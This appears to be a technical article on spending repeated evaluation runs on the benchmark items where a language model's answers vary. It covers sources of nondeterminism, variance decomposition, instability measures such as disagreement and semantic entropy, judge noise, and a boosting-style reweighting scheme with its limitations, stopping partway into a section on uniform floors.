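# Repeating evaluation prompts more often where a model's answers vary

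## Repeated runs, pass rates and the noise in a benchmark score

A benchmark for a language model is a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. An evaluator sends each prompt to the model, scores the response and reports the average score. But a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. On some prompts the answer never changes, while on others the model is right about half the time, so the result of a single attempt is close to random.

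The usual remedy for noise in a benchmark score is to run the whole benchmark several times and average the results. Adaptive resampling needs fewer runs because it gives more of the repeats to prompts on which the model's answers vary. Survey sampling and Bayesian statistics supply rules for choosing those prompts. Boosting, a machine-learning technique that gives more weight in each round to the examples earlier rounds got wrong, could supply another, though no published evaluation method appears to use the boosting update itself.

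An *item* is one prompt or task in an evaluation set, and a *run* is one fresh response from the model to an item. An item's *pass rate*, p, is the probability that a run on it has the property the evaluator is counting, such as being correct or, in a safety test, being a refusal. The *within-item variance* is the variance of the score over repeated runs of one item.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

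A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how often the draw picks something other than the most likely token, and the random seed fixes the sequence of draws. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the output should repeat exactly.

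Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes 1,000 responses to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" that a large open-weight Qwen model generated at temperature 0. There were 80 distinct texts among them. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences come from rounding. Computers round every sum, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers depends on how many requests it is processing together. This batch size changes with how busy the server is. When the lab used arithmetic routines that give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines are slower. In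 a separate test, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

Such tiny errors matter only where two tokens nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the tokens a small Qwen model chose when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 flipped, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two tokens' scores were closest. A long answer passes through more near-ties than a short one, and one flip can change everything after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found this effect in models that reason at length before answering. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's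 accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, the same model's standard deviation with BF16 was about 1 point.

Results from agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task, also vary because of the tools and the machines they run on. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. They ran each configuration on the whole benchmark ten times. A configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow the gap.

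Repeating a task on the same machine does not remove variation caused by how the machine is configured. If a task fails because it has too little memory, it will keep failing however often the evaluator repeats it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the test machines alone can move coding scores by several points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, have since recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits of their tasks to reduce this noise.

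### Pass rates differ from item to item

A run scored pass or fail is like tossing a weighted coin, so the within-item variance is p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate on that item. The variance is zero if the model always passes or always fails, 0.09 at a pass rate of 0.9, and highest, at 0.25, when the pass rate is 0.5.

The distribution of pass rates depends on the benchmark. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) ran four open models of the 2024 generation 50 times on every prompt of four benchmarks. Pass rates clustered near 0 and 1 on GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, but were spread across the whole range on the three harder benchmarks. The largest model's answers varied least.

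Coding data from Bjarnason and colleagues give a rough count of the tasks on which an agent's results vary. For one configuration, using the open model DeepSWE-preview, they estimate that five attempts solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times. The difference, 37.4%, is the share of tasks with mixed results. The other 62.6% come out the same way each time, so a single attempt would have given the same result. Some of these tasks will have pass rates such as 0.95 and would vary if run more often. For their strongest model, Devstral-2, the mixed share was 27.1%.

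How much an item's score varies between runs also depends on the model answering it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, includes an expense-reimbursement task with partial credit. Over three runs, one model's score on this task fell from 0.80 to 0.10, while another model scored 0.10 every time. A list of unstable items for one model may therefore be of little use for another.

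### Noise from the items and noise from the runs

Two things make a benchmark score uncertain. The evaluator could have picked other items, and the model could have given other answers to the items picked. The law of total variance separates them. For a single run on a randomly chosen item,

total variance = variance of p across items + average of p(1 − p) over items.

If an evaluator draws N items from a large pool and runs each one n times, the variance of the mean score is the first term divided by N, plus the second divided by N × n. More runs per item shrink only the second term, so the evaluator needs more items to shrink the first.

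Whether the first term matters at all depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how good a model is at mathematics in general must count it, because the benchmark is only a sample of mathematics. Someone who cares about these particular items, say a list of 200 requests that a model must refuse, can leave it out. For such a fixed benchmark the variance follows in two steps. The observed pass rate on an item with n runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. Runs on different items are independent, so the variances add, and averaging over N items divides their sum by N²:

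variance of the benchmark mean = (1/N²) Σ p(1 − p)/n.

The n stands inside the sum because it can differ from item to item. Adaptive resampling consists of choosing those n's well.

The published figures fit this arithmetic. DeepSWE-preview's mean score in the configuration above was 34.4%, and its ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On 500 tasks with one run each, that implies an average within-item variance of about 0.11. The total variance of a pass/fail score with a mean of 0.344 is 0.23, so about half of that variance came from the runs and half from differences between tasks. This split is approximate, because ten scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. By the same formula, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, according to the power analysis in this line of work, detecting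 a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs per task and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36.

### From Miller's advice to Wang's measurements

The standard advice on repeated runs comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends running each item several times, averaging its scores, and stopping once the run noise is small compared with the item noise. In his worked example, pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the average within-item variance is 1/6. Running each item n times therefore multiplies the variance of a single-run score by (1 + 2/n)/3. Two runs remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths, with a limit of two thirds as n grows.

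Miller added a shortcut for multiple-choice items that the model answers in a single token. The evaluator can read the probability of the correct token from the model's output, so no repetition is needed. This doesn't work if the model reasons in text before it answers.

He also warned against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise in scores. In his example, temperature 0 turns every pass rate above one half into 1 and every other pass rate into 0. This removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature also changes the system being measured, so the mean can shift too. In the data of Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 with one set of tools and 20.4% at temperature 0.

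Miller's formulas left open how large the two kinds of noise are in real benchmarks. Wang measured them in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (December 2025), using millions of item-level results. He focused on comparing two models on the same items, which Miller had also recommended. The same items tend to be hard for models of similar ability, so taking the difference item by item cancels much of the item noise. The run noise does not cancel, because the two models' random draws are independent.

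On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per item from each model, the run noise in such comparisons was typically at least twice the item noise, measured as standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that the run noise was about six times the item noise. Averaging each item's score over five successive checkpoints raised the z-score of the difference from 1.7, which is weak evidence, to 3.5, which is strong. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he calculated the smallest difference between two typical models that would be significant at the usual 5% level. It is 12 points with one answer per item and no pairing, 8 points with either pairing or averaging alone, and 2 to 4 points with both.

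Temperature can also change which kind of noise is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and he leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of evaluation.

Repetition helps most when the benchmark is fixed or when two similar models are compared on the same items. It helps less when one model's score is used to estimate its ability on unseen items, because item noise then counts in full. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports figures for this last case. Its intraclass correlations, which give the share of the variance that lies between items, range from 0.59 to 0.95 for models on a code benchmark. Repetition could therefore remove at most 41% of the variance in this case, and only 5% for the steadiest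 model.

### What the evaluator wants to estimate

So far the score has been a mean, and the mean is not always the right number. Wang gives the case of a model A that passes every item 10% of the time and a model B that always passes half the items and never passes the rest. B has much the higher mean. Yet if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, A will eventually solve everything and B will stay at half. The number the evaluator is after is the *target quantity*, and four of them call for runs in different places:

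- For the mean pass rate, runs do most good on items with pass rates near 0.5, because those add most to the sum in the formula. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling, turns this into exact shares.
- For the number of items above a threshold, the runs belong on items whose pass rates lie close to the threshold, since a few runs settle the others.
- For the worst item's pass rate, they belong on the few items that could still turn out to be the lowest.
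- For the difference between two models, they belong on items where either model's score varies, because the two within-item variances add up.

A benchmark of three items illustrates the waste in *uniform repetition*, which gives every item the same number of runs. The items have pass rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, so the true mean is 0.80. If the evaluator can do 30 runs in total, each item gets ten.

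| Item | Pass rate | Within-item variance | Runs | Share of the variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 | 26% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 74% |

The variance of the mean is (0 + 0.009 + 0.025)/9, or about 0.0038, so the standard error is 6.1 percentage points. Ten runs, a third of the total, went to item A and did nothing to reduce the error, because item A never varies. If the evaluator wanted to count the items with a pass rate above 0.85 instead, item B should get most of the runs, because 0.9 is close to that threshold and 0.5 is far below it.

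However, the evaluator does not know the pass rates beforehand. Item B passes ten runs out of ten about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and its record is then identical to item A's.

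## Measuring how unstable a model's answers are

An evaluator estimating instability from a few runs must first decide what counts as a difference between two runs. *Answer instability* is the probability that two independent runs on an item give different answers, and *score instability* is the probability that they get different scores. Only score instability requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

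A model's answers can vary from run to run while its score stays the same. Suppose the evaluator asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and four runs return 398, 406, 418 and 428. The answers are all different, but they are all wrong and score zero. As far as four runs can show, the score doesn't vary, so more runs would add little to an estimate of the mean pass rate. An evaluator who allocated runs by answer instability would still give this item many of them.

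If a fixed rule computes the score from the answer, two runs with the same answer get the same score, so scores never vary more than answers do. An item whose answer never changes therefore needs no more runs to estimate its mean score, and the evaluator can know this without knowing the correct answer. This reasoning does not show whether unstable answers are also more often wrong.

### Disagreement, entropy and flip rate

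Suppose a model gives answer X in 60% of runs, Y in 30% and Z in 10%. Two runs both give X with probability 0.6², both give Y with probability 0.3² and both give Z with probability 0.1². Writing q for the share of each answer, the probability that two runs disagree is

answer instability = 1 − Σq²,

which is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54 here. The measure is 0 if the model always gives the same answer. With K possible answers it can reach 1 − 1/K, so the ceiling is 0.5 for a yes/no question and 0.75 for four options. Applied to pass/fail scores, the formula becomes 2p(1 − p), which is twice the within-item variance.

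Entropy, −Σq ln q, is the usual alternative. It ranges from 0 to ln K, and in the example it is 0.90 out of a possible 1.10. Entropy is more sensitive to rare answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and a single other answer the remaining 10%, its disagreement is 0.18 and its entropy is 0.33. If the remaining 10% is spread evenly over ten different answers, disagreement rises only to 0.19, but entropy rises to 0.56.

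Some authors rescale entropy to lie between 0 and 1, which can distort comparisons between items with different numbers of runs. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements by models, divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of runs, since ten runs can show at most ten answers. With the shares above, the rescaled value is 0.39 after ten runs and 0.30 after twenty, so the item would appear more stable only because the evaluator ran it more often. When the number of possible answers, K, is known, dividing by ln K instead avoids this.

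A flip rate compares each run with one reference answer instead of comparing all pairs. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) used the answer to the original prompt as the reference and measured the share of three paraphrases that changed it. If the answer is "yes" for the original and "yes", "no" and "yes" for the paraphrases, the flip rate is 1/3. They also defined a binary version, which is 1 if any paraphrase changes the answer, as in this example, and 0 otherwise.

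The flip rate depends on the reference answer. For a model that answers "yes" in 90% of runs, the flip rate over repeats averages 0.1 if the reference is "yes" and 0.9 if it is "no". Weighted by how often each reference occurs, the average is 0.18, the same as disagreement. The any-change version also grows with the number of comparisons. With "yes" as the reference, it is 1 for 27% of items like this one after three repeats and for 88% after twenty, so it cannot be used to rank items with different numbers of runs.

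In tests by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, larger models tended to be more accurate and to flip less often. Within a single model, though, prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates, as they found when they gave Llama 3 70B several equivalent prompts for one task. The trend between models also has exceptions. When identifying the subtype of multiple sclerosis from clinical notes, using prompts tuned for accuracy, the open model GPT-OSS-20B was right 87% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 83%, but GPT-OSS-20B flipped on 17% of comparisons and Haiku on 7%. The test used only 50 notes and three repetitions of the tuning, so the accuracy gap could easily be noise. The gap in flip rates is larger, but it also rests on few notes.

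### Graded scores and agreement over a whole dataset

Simple disagreement is too crude for graded scores, such as marks between 0 and 1, because it treats 0.79 and 0.80 as being as far apart as 0 and 1. The variance accounts for the size of the gap. To estimate it from m runs, the evaluator adds up the squared distances from the mean and divides by m − 1. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.45 and a variance of 0.063, or a standard deviation of 0.25. For marks between 0 and 1, the true variance can't exceed 0.25. The variance equals half the average squared difference between two runs, so it is the graded counterpart of disagreement.

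Social scientists who use models to label texts often want one figure for a whole dataset. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, treat each run as if it were a separate human coder and compute Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between coders:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

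Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect, about 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. If runs disagree on 10% of comparisons where chance would give 50%, alpha is 0.8, which researchers often take to mean strong agreement. If nearly all texts have the same label, so that chance would give only 18% disagreement, the same 10% gives an alpha of 0.44. For graded scales, Barrie and colleagues replace disagreement with squared differences.

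In one study, GPT-3.5, an old model, labelled up to 500 texts 30 times each for twelve tasks at a temperature of 0.1. Agreement was high on most tasks and lowest when the model had to guess a person's vote from a profile without any political information. Alpha can show an evaluator that a set of items is unstable, but not which items need more runs.

Badly formatted output can also look like instability. In a task that sorted survey answers into issue categories, GPT-3.5 often failed to return the requested number. Agreement rose sharply once the researchers removed the malformed labels. The same filter had little effect on agreement in the vote-guessing task, where the labels themselves varied. Before counting answers, an evaluator should decide whether to treat a malformed response as a failure or as a parsing problem to fix.

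### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced *semantic entropy*, the entropy of a model's answers after grouping those with the same meaning. Without this grouping, a model that answered "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would look completely unstable, even though all three answers mean the same thing.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten responses to each question at temperature 1. A second model then judged whether one response entailed another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two responses went in the same group if each entailed the other in the context of the question. The algorithm took the responses in order, compared each with the first member of every existing group, and started a new group if none matched.

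The entropy formula uses a share for each group, which the evaluator can calculate from the model's token probabilities if they are available. Otherwise the evaluator counts responses, so a group with six of ten responses has a share of 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well as using token probabilities for detecting wrong answers. The grouping step also works with the other measures, so the evaluator can use the shares in 1 − Σq² instead of the entropy formula.

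The grouping model can wrongly split responses that mean the same thing, which raises the measured instability, or wrongly merge responses that differ, which lowers it. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, about when a television service was launched, one response gave the year 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The algorithm separated the first response from the other two, which raises the entropy of the three from 0 to 0.64, although the exact day probably didn't matter. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives similar cases in which a different order of information or an extra correct detail breaks the two-way entailment.

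If the algorithm splits a fraction s of the pairs that mean the same and merges a fraction u of the pairs that differ, an item with true disagreement D will show

measured disagreement = D(1 − u) + (1 − D)s.

For a perfectly stable item, D is 0 and the measured value is s. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how large s is. A human annotator grouped 100 responses to each of 131 questions, and the researchers checked automatic methods against these groups. For questions where the annotator had put all the responses into one group, a GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with the annotator on 80% of pairs, and a smaller model trained to detect entailment agreed on 89%. All the errors on such questions are splits, so the measured disagreement would have averaged 0.20 with the judge and 0.11 with the smaller model,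 although the true value was zero. An item with a pass rate of 0.9 would also show a disagreement of about 0.20.

Short factual answers seem easier to group. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which grouping was about 94% accurate for such answers. Most of the errors were wordy refusals that the judge had put in separate groups. An evaluator who measures refusals by grouping free text would therefore tend to overstate how much they vary.

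Sometimes there is no single correct grouping. For medical questions, *Calibrated?* (2026) tells the grouping model to group answers that recommend the same drug or class of drug. Two answers naming different drugs from one class might then count as agreement, though a pharmacist choosing a prescription would call them different. The evaluator has to decide how finely to group answers before the runs start, and should read a sample of the groups by hand. If the grouping model wrongly separates answers that mean the same thing, more runs won't remove the error, because the same phrasings will recur and be separated again.

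### What a few runs can hide

Even with perfect grouping, an unstable item can look stable over a few runs. An item with a pass rate of 0.9 gets the same score in all of four runs with probability 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or 66%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Pass rate | All of 4 runs agree | All of 8 runs agree | All of 16 runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
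| 0.7 | 25% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Four runs are usually enough to show that a model's answers to an item vary if its most common answer has a probability near 0.5. Near 0.9, four runs usually all give the same answer, and at 0.99 even sixteen usually do.

The formula 1 − Σq² is also biased when an evaluator uses observed shares for q. It in effect compares every run with every run, including itself, and a run never disagrees with itself, so the result is too low on average, by a factor of (m − 1)/m for m runs. Multiplying by m/(m − 1) removes the bias, which is the same correction as dividing by m − 1 instead of m in the variance formula. For example, if four runs give X, X, Y and Z, the raw value is 1 − (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.625, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.83. This matches the share of pairs that disagree, which is five out of six.

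The correction matters most when items have different numbers of runs. For an item with a pass rate of 0.9, whose true score instability is 0.18, the uncorrected formula averages 0.135 with four runs and 0.171 with twenty. Without the correction, items that had already received extra runs would look too unstable compared with the rest, and would receive still more runs.

Estimated entropy is also biased downward, and the bias is harder to correct because it depends on answers that the model could give but hasn't yet given. McCabe and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Suppose ten runs give X six times, Y three times and Z once. One run in ten produced an answer seen only once, which suggests that about 90% of further runs would repeat an answer already seen. A standard correction based on this figure raises the estimated entropy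 from 0.90 to 1.06.

The researchers combined this idea with a second estimate of the number of distinct meanings. They tested all twenty combinations of five models and four question sets, and in each one their version with ten runs came closer than the raw formula to a reference value from 100 runs. None of the models had more than 12 billion parameters. The correction can also overestimate entropy. On three questions, a very rare answer appeared among the first ten runs, and the corrected entropy was about ten times too high.

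Correcting for bias doesn't help when an item's runs all agree, because zero times 4/3 is still zero. With four runs, the corrected score instability of the 0.9 item can take only three values: 0 (66% of the time), 0.50 (30%) or 0.67 (5%). These estimates average 0.18, which is the true value, but each one is off by at least 0.18.

Shrinkage reduces this scatter by moving each item's estimate partway toward the average of all items. Among estimates from four runs, the highest are high partly by luck, and many of the zeros are also due to luck. Suppose the average over the benchmark is 0.20 and the evaluator moves every estimate halfway. The three possible values become 0.10, 0.35 and 0.43, and the typical (root-mean-square) error for this item falls from 0.25 to 0.13. If the item looked stable in the first four runs, its estimate is now 0.10 instead of zero, so it still gets some of the later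 runs.

However, an item that truly never varies also gets 0.10. The amount of shrinkage should depend on how much items really differ and how noisy each estimate is. If sampling noise accounts for half the spread of the estimates, shrinking them halfway is about right, though the estimate for an item with many runs should move less. Bayesian pooling calculates the amount from the data.

### Repeats, paraphrases and judges

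Everything so far concerns repeated runs of one fixed wording. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning adds another source of variation. The law of total variance, applied earlier across items, can be applied across wordings of a single item to separate the variation between wordings from the variation between runs of the same wording.

Suppose a question has five wordings, four with a pass rate of 0.9 and one with a pass rate of 0.4, so the mean is 0.8. The variance between wordings is 0.04 and the average variance within a wording is 0.12, for a total of 0.16. Repeating only the first wording, however many times, would not reveal the variance between wordings. Running each wording once would show the total variance but could not separate the two parts, so the evaluator needs to run each wording several times.

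Paraphrasing prompts also changes what the score measures. The score becomes an average over wordings, which better describes how a model handles a request that users phrase in many ways, but it is no longer the score on the benchmark as published. Only the variation between repeats of the same wording matters for that score.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) uses the average score over different wordings. In tests of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three question sets, every model's scores shifted with the wording, often enough to change which model came first. The method picks the number of rewordings so that the mean and variance have at least a 90% chance of falling within 0.01 of their values over 100 rewordings. The number needed differed between models and question sets.

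*ReForm-Eval* (2023) measured how sensitive a model's answer to each item was to the prompt. It asked models that process both images and text each question several times, varying the instructions and the order of the answer options, and computed the entropy of the chosen options. A follow-up test on science questions varied one thing at a time. Averaged over 16 models, the entropy was 0.16 for new instructions, 0.33 for new option labels (numbers instead of letters, for example) and 0.55 for a new order of options. These were small models from 2023, so the values are weak evidence about current ones, but the test shows that an item's measured instability can depend heavily on what the evaluator varies.

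Separating the effect of wording from chance takes more runs than people tend to plan for. In a small experiment from mid-2026, researchers gave 14 models seven prompts that test for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They ran each original prompt 20 times and each of 26 variations 4 times. The models scored fairly consistently when the original was repeated, but the effects of rewording were mostly inconsistent across models and tests. On the sycophancy prompts, nearly all the models changed more under rewording than under repetition, and presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy. The difference was less clear on the other two tests. Small samples could explain some of this, because four runs of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 leave a standard error of 25 percentage points. Seven prompts are also too few to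 generalise from. The design is still useful because the 20 repeats show how much change to expect from chance alone.

Models did the scoring in that experiment, and a model judge adds its own noise. Suppose every response to an item is correct, but the judge randomly returns the wrong verdict 5% of the time. The recorded pass rate is 0.95 and the score instability is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.10, although the tested model never fails. More runs would average out this noise, but so would regrading the existing responses, which usually takes less compute.

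To measure the judge's noise, the evaluator has the judge grade the same response several times. The variance of those grades, averaged over responses, is the variance due to the judge. The evaluator then runs the tested model several times, has the judge grade each new response once, and computes the variance of these grades. Subtracting the judge's variance from this total leaves the variance due to the tested model. This method measures only the judge's random errors, so it doesn't detect a mistake the judge makes every time.

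### Choosing a measure

For the mean pass rate, the right measure is the within-item variance of the score, because it appears in the formula for the benchmark's error. Measures based on the answers, such as disagreement and entropy, can substitute when scoring is expensive or impossible. Disagreement is usually a better default than entropy because the m/(m − 1) correction makes it comparable between items with different numbers of runs.

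| Type of output | Measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail score | p(1 − p), multiplied by m/(m − 1) | Shrink the estimates, since identical scores don't prove stability |
| Multiple choice or short exact answer, unscored | 1 − Σq², multiplied by m/(m − 1) | Decide how to count malformed answers |
| Graded score | Variance, dividing by m − 1 | Grade some responses repeatedly if the judge is a model |
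| Free text, unscored | 1 − Σq² over groups of equal meaning, or semantic entropy if rare answers matter | Check a sample of the groups by hand |
| Answers to several wordings | Flip rate against the original wording | Repeat the original wording to see how often it flips by chance |
| Labels for a whole dataset | Krippendorff's alpha | Use another measure to find the unstable items |

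## Reweighting items in the style of boosting

After measuring how unstable each item is, an evaluator has to decide how many extra runs to give each one. Boosting's round-by-round reweighting is one way to do this, but boosting is a method for training classifiers, and an evaluation lacks some of the parts that make it work there.

### How AdaBoost works

As Freund and Schapire explain in *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (1999), their algorithm AdaBoost combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. A weak classifier is a simple rule that does at least slightly better than guessing, such as "an email that mentions a prize is spam". The algorithm needs training examples with known labels, and it keeps a weight for each example. With two possible labels, it works as follows:

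1. Give every example the same weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Train a weak classifier, treating examples with more weight as more important.
3. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. This sum is the weighted error, ε.
4. Compute α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0 for a classifier that does no better than guessing and grows as the error shrinks.
5. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and the weight of every other example by e^−α. Then divide all the weights by their sum.
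6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. At the end, the classifiers vote on each new case, and each vote counts in proportion to its classifier's α.

Suppose there are ten examples and the first classifier gets three wrong. Then ε is 0.3 and α is 0.42. After the update, the three misclassified examples have weights of 0.167 each and the other seven have 0.071 each. The three now make up half the total weight, so a classifier that repeated the same mistakes would have a weighted error of 0.5, no better than guessing.

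Training therefore favors a second classifier that gets those three right. If it gets three different examples wrong, its weighted error is 0.21 and its α is 0.65. If a third classifier is wrong only on the remaining four, its weighted error is 0.18 and its α is 0.75. Each example gets one wrong vote, worth at most 0.75, and two correct votes, worth at least 1.07 together. The combined classifier therefore gets all ten examples right, although no single classifier gets more than seven right.

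Freund and Schapire proved that the combined classifier's error on the training examples is at most the product over all rounds of 2√(ε(1 − ε)), where ε is the weighted error of that round's classifier. If ε is 0.3 in every round, each factor is 0.917 and the bound after fifty rounds is 1.3%.

For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Freund and Schapire suggest sampling examples with probabilities equal to their weights and training on the sample. An evaluator can choose which items to run in the same way.

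### The evaluation version

In an evaluation, items take the place of training examples and instability takes the place of labelled error. Writing u for an item's instability, which can be either answer or score instability, the procedure is:

1. Run every item a few times as a pilot, estimate u for each, and give all items the same weight.
2. Multiply each item's weight by exp(ηu), then divide all the weights by their sum.
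3. Draw a batch of items at random, with probabilities equal to the weights.
4. Run each drawn item several more times and re-estimate its u from all its runs so far.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The evaluator chooses η (eta), which sets how much extra weight unstable items get in each round. The pilot needs at least two runs per item, because variation can't be measured from a single run.

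In the three-item benchmark from earlier, items A, B and C have pass rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, so their score instabilities are 0, 0.18 and 0.50. With η = 1 and perfect estimates of u, each round multiplies A's weight by 1, B's by 1.20 and C's by 1.65 before normalising.

| Rounds | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 27.8% | 52.8% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 15.7% | 77.9% |
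| 10 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 95.5% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

In the early rounds, the reweighting shifts runs away from the item that never varies, as the evaluator wants. By round ten, item B gets less than 4% of the draws even though its score varies, and a split this lopsided makes the benchmark's mean score less precise than running each item equally often would.

The procedure keeps AdaBoost's equal starting weights, multiplicative update and sampling by weight, but it has no weak learners, because the evaluator runs the same model in every round without training it. The result is a set of pass rates rather than a combined classifier. The theorem about falling error therefore doesn't apply, and it gives no reason to think that reweighting makes a benchmark score more accurate.

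The two procedures also give more weight to different items. AdaBoost keeps raising the weight of an example that every classifier gets wrong. In the evaluation version, an item that the model always fails has a score instability of zero, so it gets no more weight than an item the model always passes. This is reasonable when the aim is to estimate a mean, because a few runs are enough to establish the pass rate of either item.

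AdaBoost calculates its step size, α, from the weighted error in each round, whereas here the evaluator has to choose the step size, η. η and the number of rounds affect the final weights only through their product, so η = 1 for ten rounds gives the same weights as η = 0.1 for a hundred. One way to choose η is to decide on the ratio R between the final weights of the most unstable item and a stable one. For pass/fail scores, u is at most 0.5, so reaching R after T rounds requires η = 2 ln(R)/T. A tenfold ratio after ten rounds gives η = 0.46, and the weights in the example become 7.5%, 17.2% and 75.2%.

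The choice of instability measure matters more here than under a gentler rule. Answer instability can approach 1 on an open-ended question even if every answer is wrong, as in the earlier multiplication example. With η = 1, such an item would have 148 times item C's weight after ten rounds.

### Why the weights never settle

In AdaBoost, raising an example's weight makes the next classifier more likely to classify it correctly, and if it does, the weight falls again. The evaluated model doesn't change in response to the weights, so item C is as unstable in round twenty as in round one.

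The ratio between the weights of two items with instabilities u₁ and u₂ after t rounds is

exp(ηt(u₁ − u₂)).

This ratio keeps growing unless the two are exactly equal. C's weight relative to B's grows by 38% per round, to about 25 times B's after ten rounds and 600 times after twenty. A smaller η only delays this. With enough rounds, the most unstable item gets nearly all the runs, even if the next item is almost as unstable.

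The update is closely related to Hedge, a method without weak learners from which Freund and Schapire (1995) derived AdaBoost in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. They illustrate its purpose with a gambler who divides his bets among several friends and, after each race, shifts money toward those who have lost least. In its simplest form, Hedge multiplies each friend's weight by β raised to the power of that friend's loss, where β is between 0 and 1 and losses run from 0 to 1. If the loss is 1 − u and β is e^−η, the normalised weights are the same as those from exp(ηu).

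With a suitable β, Hedge guarantees that the gambler's average loss per race approaches that of the best single friend. The gap shrinks at least as fast as √(ln N/T), up to a constant, for N friends and T races. In an evaluation, this means the average instability of the sampled items approaches that of the most unstable item. In the example, it rises from 0.23 under equal weights to 0.48 after ten rounds, and the maximum is 0.50. The update is therefore good for finding the most unstable item, but a benchmark mean depends on every item.

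The guarantee also assumes that the gambler sees every friend's result after every race, including the friends he bet little on. An evaluator sees results only for the items they run, which causes two problems.

One problem is that a mistake in the pilot can persist. Item B would usually look stable in a pilot of four runs, and its weight would then shrink as fast as A's. By round ten, only about one draw in 150 would go to B, so the evaluator would be unlikely to discover that B's score varies.

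The other arises if the evaluator updates the weights of only the items drawn in that round. Take two items that both have u = 0.5. Whichever is drawn first has its probability raised from 50% to 62%, which makes it more likely to be drawn again. After three draws in a row, its probability is 82%. Eventually one of the two, determined by chance, gets all the draws. Updating every item's weight from its latest estimate, as in step 2 above, avoids this.

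### Floors, caps, decay and additive updates

A *uniform floor* sets aside a fixed share of the runs and spreads it equally over all items. If the share is γ (gamma) and there are N items, each item's probability of being drawn is

(1 − γ) × weight + γ/N.

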